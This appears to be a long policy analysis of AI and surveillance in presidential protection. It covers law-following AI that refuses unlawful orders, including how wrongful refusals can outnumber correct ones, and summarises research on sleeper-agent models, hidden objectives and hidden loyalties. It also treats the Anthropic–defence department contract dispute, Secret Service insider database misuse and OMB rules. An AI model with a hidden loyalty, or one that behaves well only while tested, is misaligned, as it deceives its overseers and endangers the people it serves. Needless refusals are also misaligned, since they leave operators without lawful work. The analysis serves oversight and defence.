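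Now suppose a system runs the gates, cameras and drones at a president's residence. Officers arrive at six in the morning with a warrant for his arrest, and the head of the guard orders the system to lock the gates. The system would have to work through several questions:

1. Which laws apply? Guards may keep intruders out, but obstructing court officers is a crime.
2. Are these people court officers, and is the warrant genuine and still in force?
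3. Does an exception apply, such as a rule protecting military secrets?
4. Would locking the gates obstruct the warrant, or only delay the officers while someone checks it?

If the answers all indicate a crime, the system refuses, explains why and records the order. But if the gates are already shut, a system that simply stops working leaves the officers outside, which is what the head of the guard wanted. Its designers therefore have to decide what else the system does when it refuses. The best choice here is probably to release the gates to manual control, so that any guard can open them.

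The system will often be unsure. Let p be the probability that an order is unlawful, U the harm from obeying it if it is unlawful, and R the harm from refusing it if it is lawful. Obeying costs pU on average and refusing costs (1 − p)R, so the system should refuse when

p > R/(R + U).

| Order | U | R | Refuse if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the morning's camera footage | 9 | 1 | 10% |
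| Lock the gates | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Stop an approaching drone | 1 | 99 | 99% |

The numbers in the second row mean that letting in attackers would be nine times as bad as blocking a lawful arrest for a morning. Refusing only clear violations therefore makes sense at the gate, but it is much too lax for the footage, which the system could easily keep for another day.

The system could also ask someone whether the order to lock the gates is lawful. If it thinks the order is as likely to be unlawful as lawful, the expected harm is 0.5 from obeying and 4.5 from refusing. If calling the court would cause a delay that does only 0.1 of harm, the system should call whenever the probability that the order is unlawful is between 10 per cent and about 99 per cent. If the people at the gate are already shooting, the delay may do nearly as much harm as a refusal, and the system should lock the gates immediately.

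### Testing the proposal

Courts often disagree about what the law requires. Two South Korean courts, for example, reached opposite verdicts on whether the guard's former chief had destroyed evidence by wiping officials' phones. No system could have predicted both verdicts, but a system could have requested a second opinion before deleting anything, which would have taken very little effort.

To guard against forged warrants, a court could digitally sign each one, and the system would check the signature. A forger would then have to steal the court's signing key or bribe someone who uses it. The head of the guard could also deceive the system by telling it that real officers are impostors or by cutting its connection to the court. If the connection is lost, the gates should return to manual control instead of the system relying on what he tells it.

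Even if a system rarely makes mistakes, its wrongful refusals can outnumber its correct ones. Suppose a service gives its system 10,000 orders a year, one of them unlawful, and the system wrongly refuses one lawful order in a thousand. It will refuse about ten lawful orders for every unlawful one, and officers will get used to overriding it. If one of those ten is an order to lock out an assassin, someone may die.

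The best reply to these problems is that the system doesn't have to judge orders well, because when it declines a doubtful one, the official can still ask guards to carry it out by hand. He then needs their cooperation. Guards will lock a gate if they see that a visitor has a gun, but they may refuse if they see that he has papers signed by a judge. This reply works for gates, files and watch lists, where a person can take over, but not for a drone that arrives in seconds. A service should settle the legal limits on those systems beforehand.

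It is much less certain whether developers can make the refusals reliable. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) accepts much of the proposal's legal side, which gives AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons, but doubts that training can make legal compliance last. An agent might appear to obey the law during tests and stop once supervision weakens. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which supports the proposal, says that governments should verify an agent's obedience to the law before giving it any power. That verification has to catch agents that behave well only during tests.

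### Looking for hidden loyalties

An official who orders an AI system to break the law leaves an order that someone could find, but a system with a hidden loyalty may break the law without being ordered to, and its operator may not know the loyalty exists.

Researchers have studied this by building models with hidden behaviour and then trying to remove or detect it. Much of the work comes from Anthropic, the company in the contract dispute described below. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made them look safer than they were.

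A follow-up by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), was more encouraging. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. Given one case in which a model was about to misbehave and one in which it wasn't, the classifier correctly identified which was which more than 99 per cent of the time. However, sleeper agents made by researchers may be easier to catch than real ones.

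In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model without telling them what was wrong with it. The model had a hidden objective of scoring well with the flawed automated graders used in AI training, even when that was worse for its users. Three teams, which could examine the model's internals and its training data, discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers, and did not find it.

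*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, addresses loyalty more directly. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, including secret loyalties to particular countries, and the models do not reveal these behaviours when asked directly. An AI agent audited the models and performed best with tools that needed only the models' answers, though its success depended heavily on the kind of training that had produced the behaviour. The earlier study used human auditors, so the two studies don't settle how much access an inspector needs. A protective service would be wise to demand full access in its contract, since it can always use less.

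A clean audit is useful but can't prove that a system is safe. If one system in a hundred had a hidden loyalty and audits caught three in four such systems, a clean result would cut the chance of a hidden loyalty from 1 per cent to about 0.25 per cent. The real detection rate may be far lower. If a system misbehaves only when it sees one particular face, testers could show it 10,000 other faces without detecting the problem.

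Forethought recommends buying from several suppliers, which can help or hurt depending on the arrangement. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5 per cent chance of selling a compromised system.

| How the service uses the three systems | Chance that a hidden loyalty can do harm |
|---|---|
| Any one of them can act alone | 14% |
| Two of the three must agree | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 0.01% |

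With only one supplier the chance is 5 per cent, so three systems that can each fly armed drones are worse than one. If all three must agree, a single faulty system could stop the service from catching a hostile drone. Requiring two of the three to agree is a reasonable compromise, but it protects less if the suppliers all built their systems on the same underlying model.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department

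The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used a government version of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since March 2025. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

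The limits on use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. If the department had broken the terms in secret, Anthropic would probably not have known.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

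On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other suppliers had not raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

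The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The president's order also affected the Department of Homeland Security, which contains the Secret Service. The department's leaders told staff to set up firewall blocks against Anthropic's tools for all its users.

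Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic wanted terms that constrained the department beyond the law, sought an approval role in operational decisions and had become increasingly hostile in the press. He also feared that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. In a later declaration, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the department in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits. Two days after the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and said he thought they were "very close".

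Hegseth made the designation under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

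The final rulings also reached opposite results. The table draws on Lin's order, MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* and The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
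| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Also manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated against criticism | The department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term |
| Fair process | Anthropic got no hearing before the penalties | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
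| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the government, by two votes to one |

The statutes' differences partly explain this, but the judges also viewed the technology differently. Lin emphasised that Anthropic had no access to a model after delivery. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude after that point, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court still thought it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It pointed to government requests that Claude had refused, and said the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Lin had considered refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic had worked with the government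 to fix that problem.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). She said the majority's reading lets the defence secretary make contractors choose between accepting his demands and risking designation as a national security threat. In her view, Congress wrote the law to address dangers such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

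Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, and the department's exclusion of Claude remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

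### Who should decide what a government may do with AI

The case for leaving these decisions to government is strongest in an emergency, because a protective service can't telephone a company for permission when a drone is 50 seconds away. Voters can also remove a president but not a company's chief executive. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, says that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier means no harm. A company could also abuse its position, for example by withdrawing its software from the guards of a candidate it disliked.

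On the other side, a supplier that declines a job is not giving the customer orders. Lin noted that the department was free to choose another supplier, and Hegseth himself said it had many. A supplier may also know things about its product that the buyer doesn't. This supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons better than its limit on surveillance, because Anthropic has relevant technical expertise on whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. It has no special authority on the political question of how much surveillance a country should allow, although it may still refuse to take part.

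An "all lawful uses" clause also gives the executive more discretion than it seems to. Legislatures and courts determine what is lawful, but the executive usually acts first, on its own lawyers' advice. If AI makes a new kind of surveillance possible and Congress has not yet legislated on it, the clause permits that surveillance. Officials who benefit from this gap in the law are unlikely to press Congress to close it.

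A supplier's refusal doesn't close the gap well either, because the government needs only one company to accept. If five companies could do the job and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse is only about 33 per cent. One company's refusal can reliably block a use only when nobody else can match its technology, which is also when its power over an elected government would be most worrying. Forethought counts technically enforced contract terms among the safeguards that a leader can't remove alone. Anthropic's terms had no technical enforcement, and Hegseth removed them by dropping the company as a supplier.

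A supplier should be free to decline some uses, and a government should be free to choose another supplier without punishing the first. A protective service needs to know the limits before it buys. A company that doesn't want its system used to watch protesters, for example, can say so when the service asks for bids rather than on the day of an event such as an inauguration. The contract should also bar the supplier from shutting the system off remotely and require enough notice of any withdrawal for the service to install and test a replacement.

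The appeals court's reasoning could also cause problems for law-following AI. The majority treated Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating the product, and held that the motive did not matter. A supplier that trained a model to refuse unlawful orders might be treated the same way if its customer objected. The customer could argue that a system that stops to consider a warrant might fail to engage. A supplier would be much safer if Congress required such refusals, because the department could then hardly call them an unwanted limit on lawful use.

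## Access controls, logs and misuse by insiders

An official who wants to misuse a protective service's systems often needs only a password that lets him look someone up, and may not need an AI system loyal to him or a supplier willing to help. Protective databases hold criminal records, health histories and old threats, and many employees have a legitimate reason to open some of these files.

Most of the evidence in this section is about the Secret Service, and much of it comes from the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), which investigates the department's agencies. The findings on phone tracking concern criminal investigations, not protection. The argument about AI is theoretical, and its calculations are illustrative.

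### One search, step by step

Suppose an analyst tries to search a threat database for a columnist who insulted the president. He has logged in with a personal card, which identifies him. He must enter a purpose, such as a case number, and the system checks whether people in his role may open threat files. Because the search is for a journalist, a second person must approve it. A log that the analyst can't alter records his name, the time, the purpose and every record he opens. Later, a reviewer compares the log with the case, and a manager punishes him if he had no good reason to look.

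| Control | What it stops | How a senior insider could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal login | Outsiders and shared accounts | Tell a junior to search, so that only the junior's name appears |
| Stated purpose | Idle curiosity | Open a threat case on the columnist |
| Permission by role | Staff whose work never needs such records | Widen the role, or move a friend into it |
| Second approval | One person acting alone | Choose the approver |
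| Log the user can't alter | Denying the search afterwards | Order an administrator to delete the log |
| Later review | Repeated or obvious misuse | Choose the reviewer, or never ask for a review |
| Sanction | People who fear for their jobs | Decline to punish |

A senior insider can use his ordinary powers to give orders, make appointments and set policy to misuse a system without hacking it. The controls restrain him only if someone he can't command runs at least one of them. In South Korea, for example, the head of the presidential guard could erase officials' phone data because his own service ran the phones.

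### The congressman's job application

On 24 March 2015, Secret Service director Joseph Clancy testified to a House committee about misconduct by two supervisors. Eighteen minutes into the hearing, a senior agent at headquarters looked up the committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, in the Master Central Index, a database from the 1980s that held criminal cases, protective intelligence and staff records. The agent found that Chaffetz had applied to join the service in 2003 and been turned down without an interview. The agent phoned a colleague in Dallas, who opened the record five minutes after the first search.

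By 2 April, when the press reported the rejection, 45 employees had opened the record about 60 times. Only four of them arguably had a legitimate need to do so, according to DHS OIG's *Investigation into the Improper Access and Distribution of Information* (2015). Hundreds more probably heard the story. One agent sent to New York to help protect the visiting Afghan president found many of the roughly 70 agents at the briefing talking about it.

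The Secret Service database had a personal login and a warning screen, which one agent admitted he had never read. Others thought it was fine to look because it was "our database". Access was not limited by role, and some 5,414 employees, about six in seven of the service's staff, could see everything in the database, according to DHS OIG's *USSS Faces Challenges Protecting Sensitive Case Management Systems and Data* (2016).

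Limiting access by role would have stopped most of the 45, but probably not the agent in Dallas. His job consisted largely of investigating applicants, so any sensible role would have let him open job applications, even though he had no reason to open this one. Requiring a second approval, or adding a field for a case number, would have been more likely to stop him.

The log showed which 45 people had opened the record and when each first did so. It couldn't reliably show how often someone had reopened it within one session, or who had talked to reporters. Nobody acted on the log in time to limit the damage. The third person opened the record at 2.23 p.m. on the first day, about four hours after the first. If the database had then locked the record, the other 42 would have needed permission to open it. All four people with a legitimate need were among those 42, but they could have waited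 for permission, because looking up a rejected job application isn't urgent.

Eighteen senior supervisors knew or should have known that staff were opening the record. Kathy Michalko, who ran the Washington field office, told her staff to stop, and nobody there opened it again. She didn't tell headquarters, and another 25 people elsewhere later opened it. A deputy assistant director said she had tried to brief the deputy director, Craig Magaw, and that he dismissed her with "Yeah, yeah we know," but Magaw didn't remember this.

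Clancy told investigators that he first heard a rumour about the application on 1 April. After the inspector general published that account, Clancy said he now believed he had heard it on 25 March, though he still did not remember it. Two officials said they had told him that day, according to DHS OIG's *Addendum to the September 25, 2015 Memorandum of Investigation* (2015). The inspector general could not establish whether Clancy understood that his staff were opening the file, but found that the service took no agency-wide step to stop them until the press reported the story.

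Chaffetz called the episode "a tactic designed to intimidate and embarrass me" in the House Oversight Committee's *Chaffetz Statement on the Unauthorized Access of Personal Information* (2015). The first agent said the motive was curiosity about why Chaffetz seemed so hostile to Clancy. One assistant director suggested in an email that someone should leak the information, although he denied telling anyone to do it and investigators had no evidence that he had. Most of the 45 were probably gossiping, but gossip about an overseer can also weaken oversight. One of Clancy's predecessors recalled that, at a lunch Clancy gave for them, someone said Chaffetz should withdraw from overseeing the service if the story was true.

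The sanctions came in May 2016, 14 months after the first search. The homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, reviewed the conduct of 57 employees, including 11 senior officials, and disciplined 41 of them, AP reported. One received a letter of reprimand, and others lost up to 45 days' pay. The rest had their punishments suspended on condition that they avoid further misconduct for five years, according to Federal Times. The agent who had confirmed the story to the Washington Post resigned, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute him. Johnson said there was no evidence that the director or deputy director deserved a reprimand, NPR (2016) reported.

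An ordinary agent would probably hesitate after seeing 41 colleagues punished. But Chaffetz had advantages that most victims lack. His committee's staff were among those who asked for the investigation, and newspapers wanted the story. If agents had passed around the columnist's file, she might never have found out.

### The systems that replaced the old database

The service retired the old database in July 2015 and moved its contents to five newer systems, including the one that now holds threat cases. The inspector general's 2016 audit found that the problem remained. The access policy dated from 2003 and didn't include the principle of least privilege, under which users get only the access their job requires. The service had not decided which events to log on some systems, and one older system could not keep audit records. Almost all ordinary users were still logging in without their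 identity cards.

Chaffetz's application also moved to the new systems and stayed in two of them until around New Year 2016, nine months after the leak, because the service kept applicants' records for 20 years. Its own records officer concluded that this period was "likely just precautionary". Deleting the application years earlier would have protected Chaffetz better than any password, because employees would have had nothing to open. Deleting old threat files is harder, because a threat from five years ago may matter when the man who made it turns up at a rally.

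The service's privacy officer was in a weak position to object. Department rules required a full-time officer who reported directly to the director, but the officer spent half their time on freedom-of-information work and had four layers of management between them and the director. The service accepted all ten recommendations the audit made to it.

### Phone tracking and bought location data

Two audits in 2023 examined more powerful tools, including cell-site simulators. A cell-site simulator imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it, which lets the operator locate one of them in real time. According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2023), federal officers need both a search warrant and a court order to use one. The court order falls under the law on pen registers, which originally recorded the numbers a phone dialled.

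*Secret Service and ICE Did Not Always Adhere to Statute and Policies* (2023), an inspector general's report, examined how the Secret Service and ICE's investigative arm used cell-site simulators in criminal investigations. The breaches dated from 2020 and 2021, according to The Record's *Secret Service, ICE carried out illegal stingray surveillance, government watchdog says*. In the cases auditors reviewed, officers had obtained the search warrants they needed. The failures came in urgent cases, HSToday reported. An emergency can excuse officers from getting a warrant, but they still need a pen register order, according to EFF, a digital-rights group, and both agencies sometimes went without one. The inspector general made six recommendations.

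The other audit covered location histories that agencies buy from companies, which collect them partly through the advertising identifiers on people's phones. An agency doesn't need a judge's approval to buy this data, so a privacy impact assessment is one of the few checks before anyone uses it. By law, the assessment must be approved before the purchase. The Secret Service, ICE and Customs and Border Protection all bought and used location data without following the department's privacy rules. The inspector general blamed weak internal controls and a departmental privacy office that "did not follow or enforce its own privacy policies", according to EPIC's *DHS OIG* (2023).

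FedScoop reported that a border agency employee used location data to track coworkers for no investigative purpose. As in the Chaffetz case, an insider misused access to personal records, but a location history can reveal more than an embarrassing job application from 2003, including where a colleague sleeps.

According to 9to5Mac, law enforcement agencies had copies of this audit about a month before 404 Media put a redacted version online.

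The department has been slow to fix the problems. It set up a working group on commercial data in 2022, but by April 2023 the group had not issued a policy. Senator Ron Wyden has since written to the inspector general that the recommendation for a department-wide policy is still open. ICE stopped buying location data after the audit, but Wyden cites reports that it has started again, including through a 2025 contract with a company called Penlink for a location-tracking product. Those reports don't concern the Secret Service. Biometric Update's *DHS quietly built pathway to track Americans through advertising data economy* shows that the 2023 findings were still part of the debate about the department's surveillance in 2026.

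The Secret Service has since published a privacy assessment for its Helix camera system, but apparently no separate one for the Sentry app. Because an audit found that the agency had broken the rule on assessments, it should be especially careful to publish them for new tools.

### What AI adds to one person's reach

The agents who looked up Chaffetz typed in a name and read one record. Suppose an analyst takes 20 minutes to search several databases by hand and write a file on one person. Covering all 535 members of Congress would take about four and a half working weeks, and somebody might notice in that time. Software that took half a minute per person would finish in about four and a half hours.

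AI also lets people search files without having a name to look up. An official could ask for everyone who has complained about the service and has a history of depression. A simple log would record one question, even though the software might have read 10,000 files to answer it. The log therefore has to list every file the software reads and identify the person who asked. If an AI agent searches through its own account, the log may show only that account and not the official who made the request.

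Role-based permissions are harder to enforce when staff search records through AI software. Suppose an analyst is not allowed to open medical records, but the software can because it also serves staff who need them. When he asks for a summary about a columnist, it might mention her stay in hospital. Telling the model to keep medical details secret is a weak defence, since models sometimes fail to follow instructions. It is safer to let the software search only records that the user is allowed to open.

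Even when access controls limit which records an employee may open, software that links those records could reveal something that none of them contains, such as someone's visits to a clinic every Tuesday. A protection service could treat the finished profile as a sensitive record in itself, and require a second approval for any request that profiles someone outside an open case or covers more than, say, 20 people.

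### Letting software read the logs

People can't read logs on this scale. If 5,414 users each make 20 searches a day, the log grows by about 108,000 entries daily. At five minutes per entry, reading them all would take more than 1,100 reviewers. Software that picked out the most suspicious 1 per cent would reduce that to 11 or 12.

Random checks of search logs are a weak safeguard against an official who makes few improper searches. A reviewer who reads a random 2 per cent of entries has about a 70 per cent chance of seeing at least one of 60 improper searches, but only a 2 per cent chance if the official makes just one.

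Software can look for better clues, such as searches that belong to no open case or that concern lawmakers, journalists, colleagues or former spouses. It could also detect several people opening the same dormant file, which would have caught the Chaffetz searches on the first afternoon. But software that looks only for unusual behaviour could miss misuse once it becomes common. By the second day, 20 people had opened Chaffetz's record, so another search for it would have looked much like the earlier ones.

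It is harder to decide who should control the monitoring software. If the director's office controls it, the office can exempt senior accounts or raise the alert threshold until nothing those accounts do triggers an alert. The office can also use the software to look for whistleblowers, because a log of who opened a damaging file lists people who might have reported it. Someone outside the service should therefore run at least part of the review.

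An outside reviewer still needs access to the data. FedScoop reported that the inspector general, in an audit of the Secret Service's travel and equipment records, said the service had delayed access to the relevant systems for more than 130 days. The service disputed this and said the law did not oblige the department to give auditors direct access. Sharing logs of protective searches does carry risks, because they could reveal whom the service is worried about and where a protectee is going next, and each extra copy gives spies another chance to get them.

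A partial answer is to give the outsider proof of the log without its contents. Each night, the service's computer turns the day's log into a short string of characters, called a hash, and sends the hash to a court or an inspector general. Changing even one entry would change the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the entries from it. An auditor who later obtains the log can compute the hash again and compare the two. If they differ, someone has altered the log, and if the service says it has lost the log, she at least knows that one existed. A hash can't reveal a search that the system never recorded, so she would also need to run a few test searches and check that they appear in the log.

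### Emergencies

All these controls take time, and sometimes a protective service has very little. Suppose that at two in the morning, before a presidential visit, an analyst finds that a man who posted a threat has just checked into a hotel on the route. She needs his medical history, but the person who approves such searches is asleep. A half-hour delay might be harmless then, but not if the man were already at a checkpoint.

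Strict access limits can also hide a connection. If the man once threatened a governor and the record of the threat is in a restricted system, the analyst may not know to ask for it. The database could show her that a restricted record exists without showing its contents, although even that reveals something about him.

Most searches don't need to wait for a second person's approval. When an analyst is assigned to an open case and searches for the person it concerns, the system can grant access immediately and record the search. It can require a second approval for other searches, such as those outside a case or those covering large numbers of people.

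In urgent cases, the service could allow emergency access and require a review afterwards. An analyst would give a reason and get the record at once. Her access would expire after an hour, and a reviewer outside her chain of command would examine the search the next day. The phone-tracking audit found that officers broke the rules in just the cases where they were in a hurry, so the system should open the review automatically and withdraw emergency access from anyone, including the director, who doesn't explain a search within a day.

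The service would also need to monitor how often staff use the emergency exception. If they make 1,000 restricted searches a day and use the exception for 1 per cent of them, a reviewer can examine all ten properly. At 30 per cent, the reviewer would have 300 to examine and would probably start approving them without reading them.

Staff using emergency access should be able to open only the records that might help in an emergency, because punishing someone for misusing a record after a later review can't make hundreds of people forget what was in it. Those records could include a man's threats and his medical history, but never a congressman's old job application.

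## Legal limits and outside oversight

A protective service can set its own limits on who searches its files, but its director can drop them if they become inconvenient. Rules from outside the service are harder to drop. In the United States, however, the main rules on government AI come from the budget office of the president, who is also the Secret Service's most important protectee.

These rules cover almost every federal agency. The evidence on how agencies apply them comes mostly from border and immigration policing, because the Secret Service discloses much less. A September 2026 audit covered the Secret Service but did not examine AI. The calculations are illustrative.

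### Which uses count as high-impact

The main rules are in M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Most of it urges agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses.

A use is high-impact if the software's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. OMB also lists purposes for which agencies must presume that a use is high-impact. Several of them describe protective work:

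- identifying people by their faces or fingerprints in law enforcement
- comparing people in public places with a database of many others
- assessing the risk that an individual poses, or monitoring social media, in law enforcement
- detecting weapons in law enforcement
- controlling access to government buildings or keeping them secure
- moving robots or aircraft, or using force in active defence, where this could seriously injure people

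The Sentry app, the Helix cameras and any software that ranks threats would therefore start on the list, and the drone interceptor probably would too.

Officials can overturn the presumption that a listed use is high-impact, but they have to put in writing that it doesn't meet the definition and notify the agency's chief AI officer, who can apply the safeguards anyway. The Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory had 51 active uses that were high-impact and another 46 that officials had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, the department's reason was that the software only supported a decision. One of them is ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department said that ELITE's outputs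 were limited to address data.

The Secret Service could make a similar argument about Sentry, because it says officers always use the app with other information. That precaution is sensible, but it also gives an official a reason to take the app off the high-impact list. OMB partly addresses this problem by saying that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

The service could settle this by measuring how much the app's output changes what officers do. Suppose officers detain 60 of every 100 people whom the app links to a threat file, but only 2 of every 100 who behave the same way but whom it doesn't link to one. About 58 of the 60 detentions would then depend on the app, regardless of the policy on other information.

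### Testing, human review and waivers

Before an agency deploys a high-impact system, it has to test the system in a way that reflects how officers will use it. If the supplier won't share the code, the agency can run test cases through the system and examine the answers. It also has to write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, the quality of its data, its costs and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

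The reviewer works for the same agency, which limits her independence. If she points out that nobody has tested the app on blurred photographs taken at night, the official has to see her comment, but he can sign anyway.

After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and provide human oversight that suits the use. It must also, "when appropriate", offer people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal. These requirements don't make a person approve each action, so a drone interceptor that acts unless an officer vetoes the action might comply.

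The chief AI officer may waive any of these safeguards for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. This officer is probably the department's rather than Chris Kraft, the Secret Service's own chief AI officer, since the department compiles the inventory. The officer can't delegate the decision, and has to recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

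A protective service could easily argue that guarding the president is a critical operation and that almost any safeguard interferes with it. The duty to publish may restrain the service more than the legal test does, because a reporter can ask why a face-scanning app needs no appeals process.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, and OMB told them to stop using any high-impact system that missed the deadline. The Department of Homeland Security did not post its updated inventory until July, with most of the missing entries filled in, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had happened to those systems between April and July. The inventory does not show whether the department finished the safeguards on time and published them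 late, or kept using systems that it should have switched off.

The White House can also rewrite the safeguards without asking Congress. M-25-21 replaced the previous administration's March 2024 memorandum. The two administrations largely agreed on the minimum practices, as Anex-Ries notes, so the safeguards are less fragile than they might seem. The duty to publish an inventory is firmer still, because Congress wrote it into statute.

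### Exemptions for pilots and national security

A pilot programme is exempt from the minimum safeguards if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. Where possible, people must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable.

Sentry fits much of this description, since The Star describes a small trial in which officers usually ask for consent. However, public accounts mention no end date or certification. A person stopped by an armed officer outside the White House may also not feel free to refuse.

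An agency can move a system back into the pilot category after putting it into full use. ICE had operated a tool for capturing and analysing licence plates since September 2025. In the July 2026 inventory, ICE listed the tool as a pilot, and its entries on safeguards disappeared. FedScoop reported that the agency gave no reason. The old entries had all read "in-progress", so the public lost little information, but ICE was no longer publicly committed to finishing the safeguards.

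M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. A 2024 White House directive defined such systems to include information systems that involve intelligence activities, military command or equipment integral to weapons, and systems classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy (summarised in Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

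Whether the national security exemption covers AI used to guard a president depends on the system, not on the importance of the job. The Secret Service has had an entry in the department's public inventory, which suggests that the department does not treat all of the service's AI as exempt. A phone app that searches passport photographs probably falls under the ordinary rules. The service might argue that its drone interceptor is a weapon, but OMB's list includes active defence, so OMB evidently expected the rules to cover some uses of force.

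The ordinary rules would apply to a threat-ranking tool that used police records and public posts on an unclassified network. They would stop applying if the service moved the tool to a classified network so that it could also use intelligence reports, even if it ranked the same people in the same order.

The government has separate rules for AI in national security systems. The framework that accompanied the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* has its own category of high-impact uses, which includes some that could harm human rights or democratic values. This framework may be out of date, because Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a vendor, refers to a newer directive called NSPM 11.

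### Applying the rules to two tools

The table applies the ordinary rules to Sentry and to a hypothetical tool that decides which threats agents look at first.

| | Sentry | Threat-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Why it starts on the high-impact list | It identifies people by their faces or fingerprints | It assesses the risk that individuals pose |
| Best argument for taking it off | Officers also use other information | Agents investigate every threat, so a rank only sets the order |
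| Pilot exemption | Probably available, if the trial has an end date and a certification | Available for a short, certified trial on a few cases |
| National security exemption | Unlikely | Possible on a classified network |
| Hardest safeguard to provide | Realistic tests on a very large gallery | An appeal for someone who doesn't know his rank |

The argument for taking the ranking tool off the list is weak, because a low rank can delay a case until it is too late. The department has also treated a similar tool as high-impact. ICE's "Hurricane Score" rated immigrants outside detention from one to five, with higher scores for those more likely to disappear. FedScoop reported that ICE had used it since February 2019 but has now retired it. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that it had not helped in the way ICE intended.

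Appeals against threat scores are difficult to arrange. Suppose a man gets a high score after posting a drunken joke about the vice president. He could explain himself if the service notified him, but notifying everyone with a high score would also warn real attackers. The service could probably argue that an appeal isn't "appropriate". Homeland Security has already listed an appeals process as not applicable to one high-impact screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration. Anex-Ries's colleague Tom Bowman objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained.

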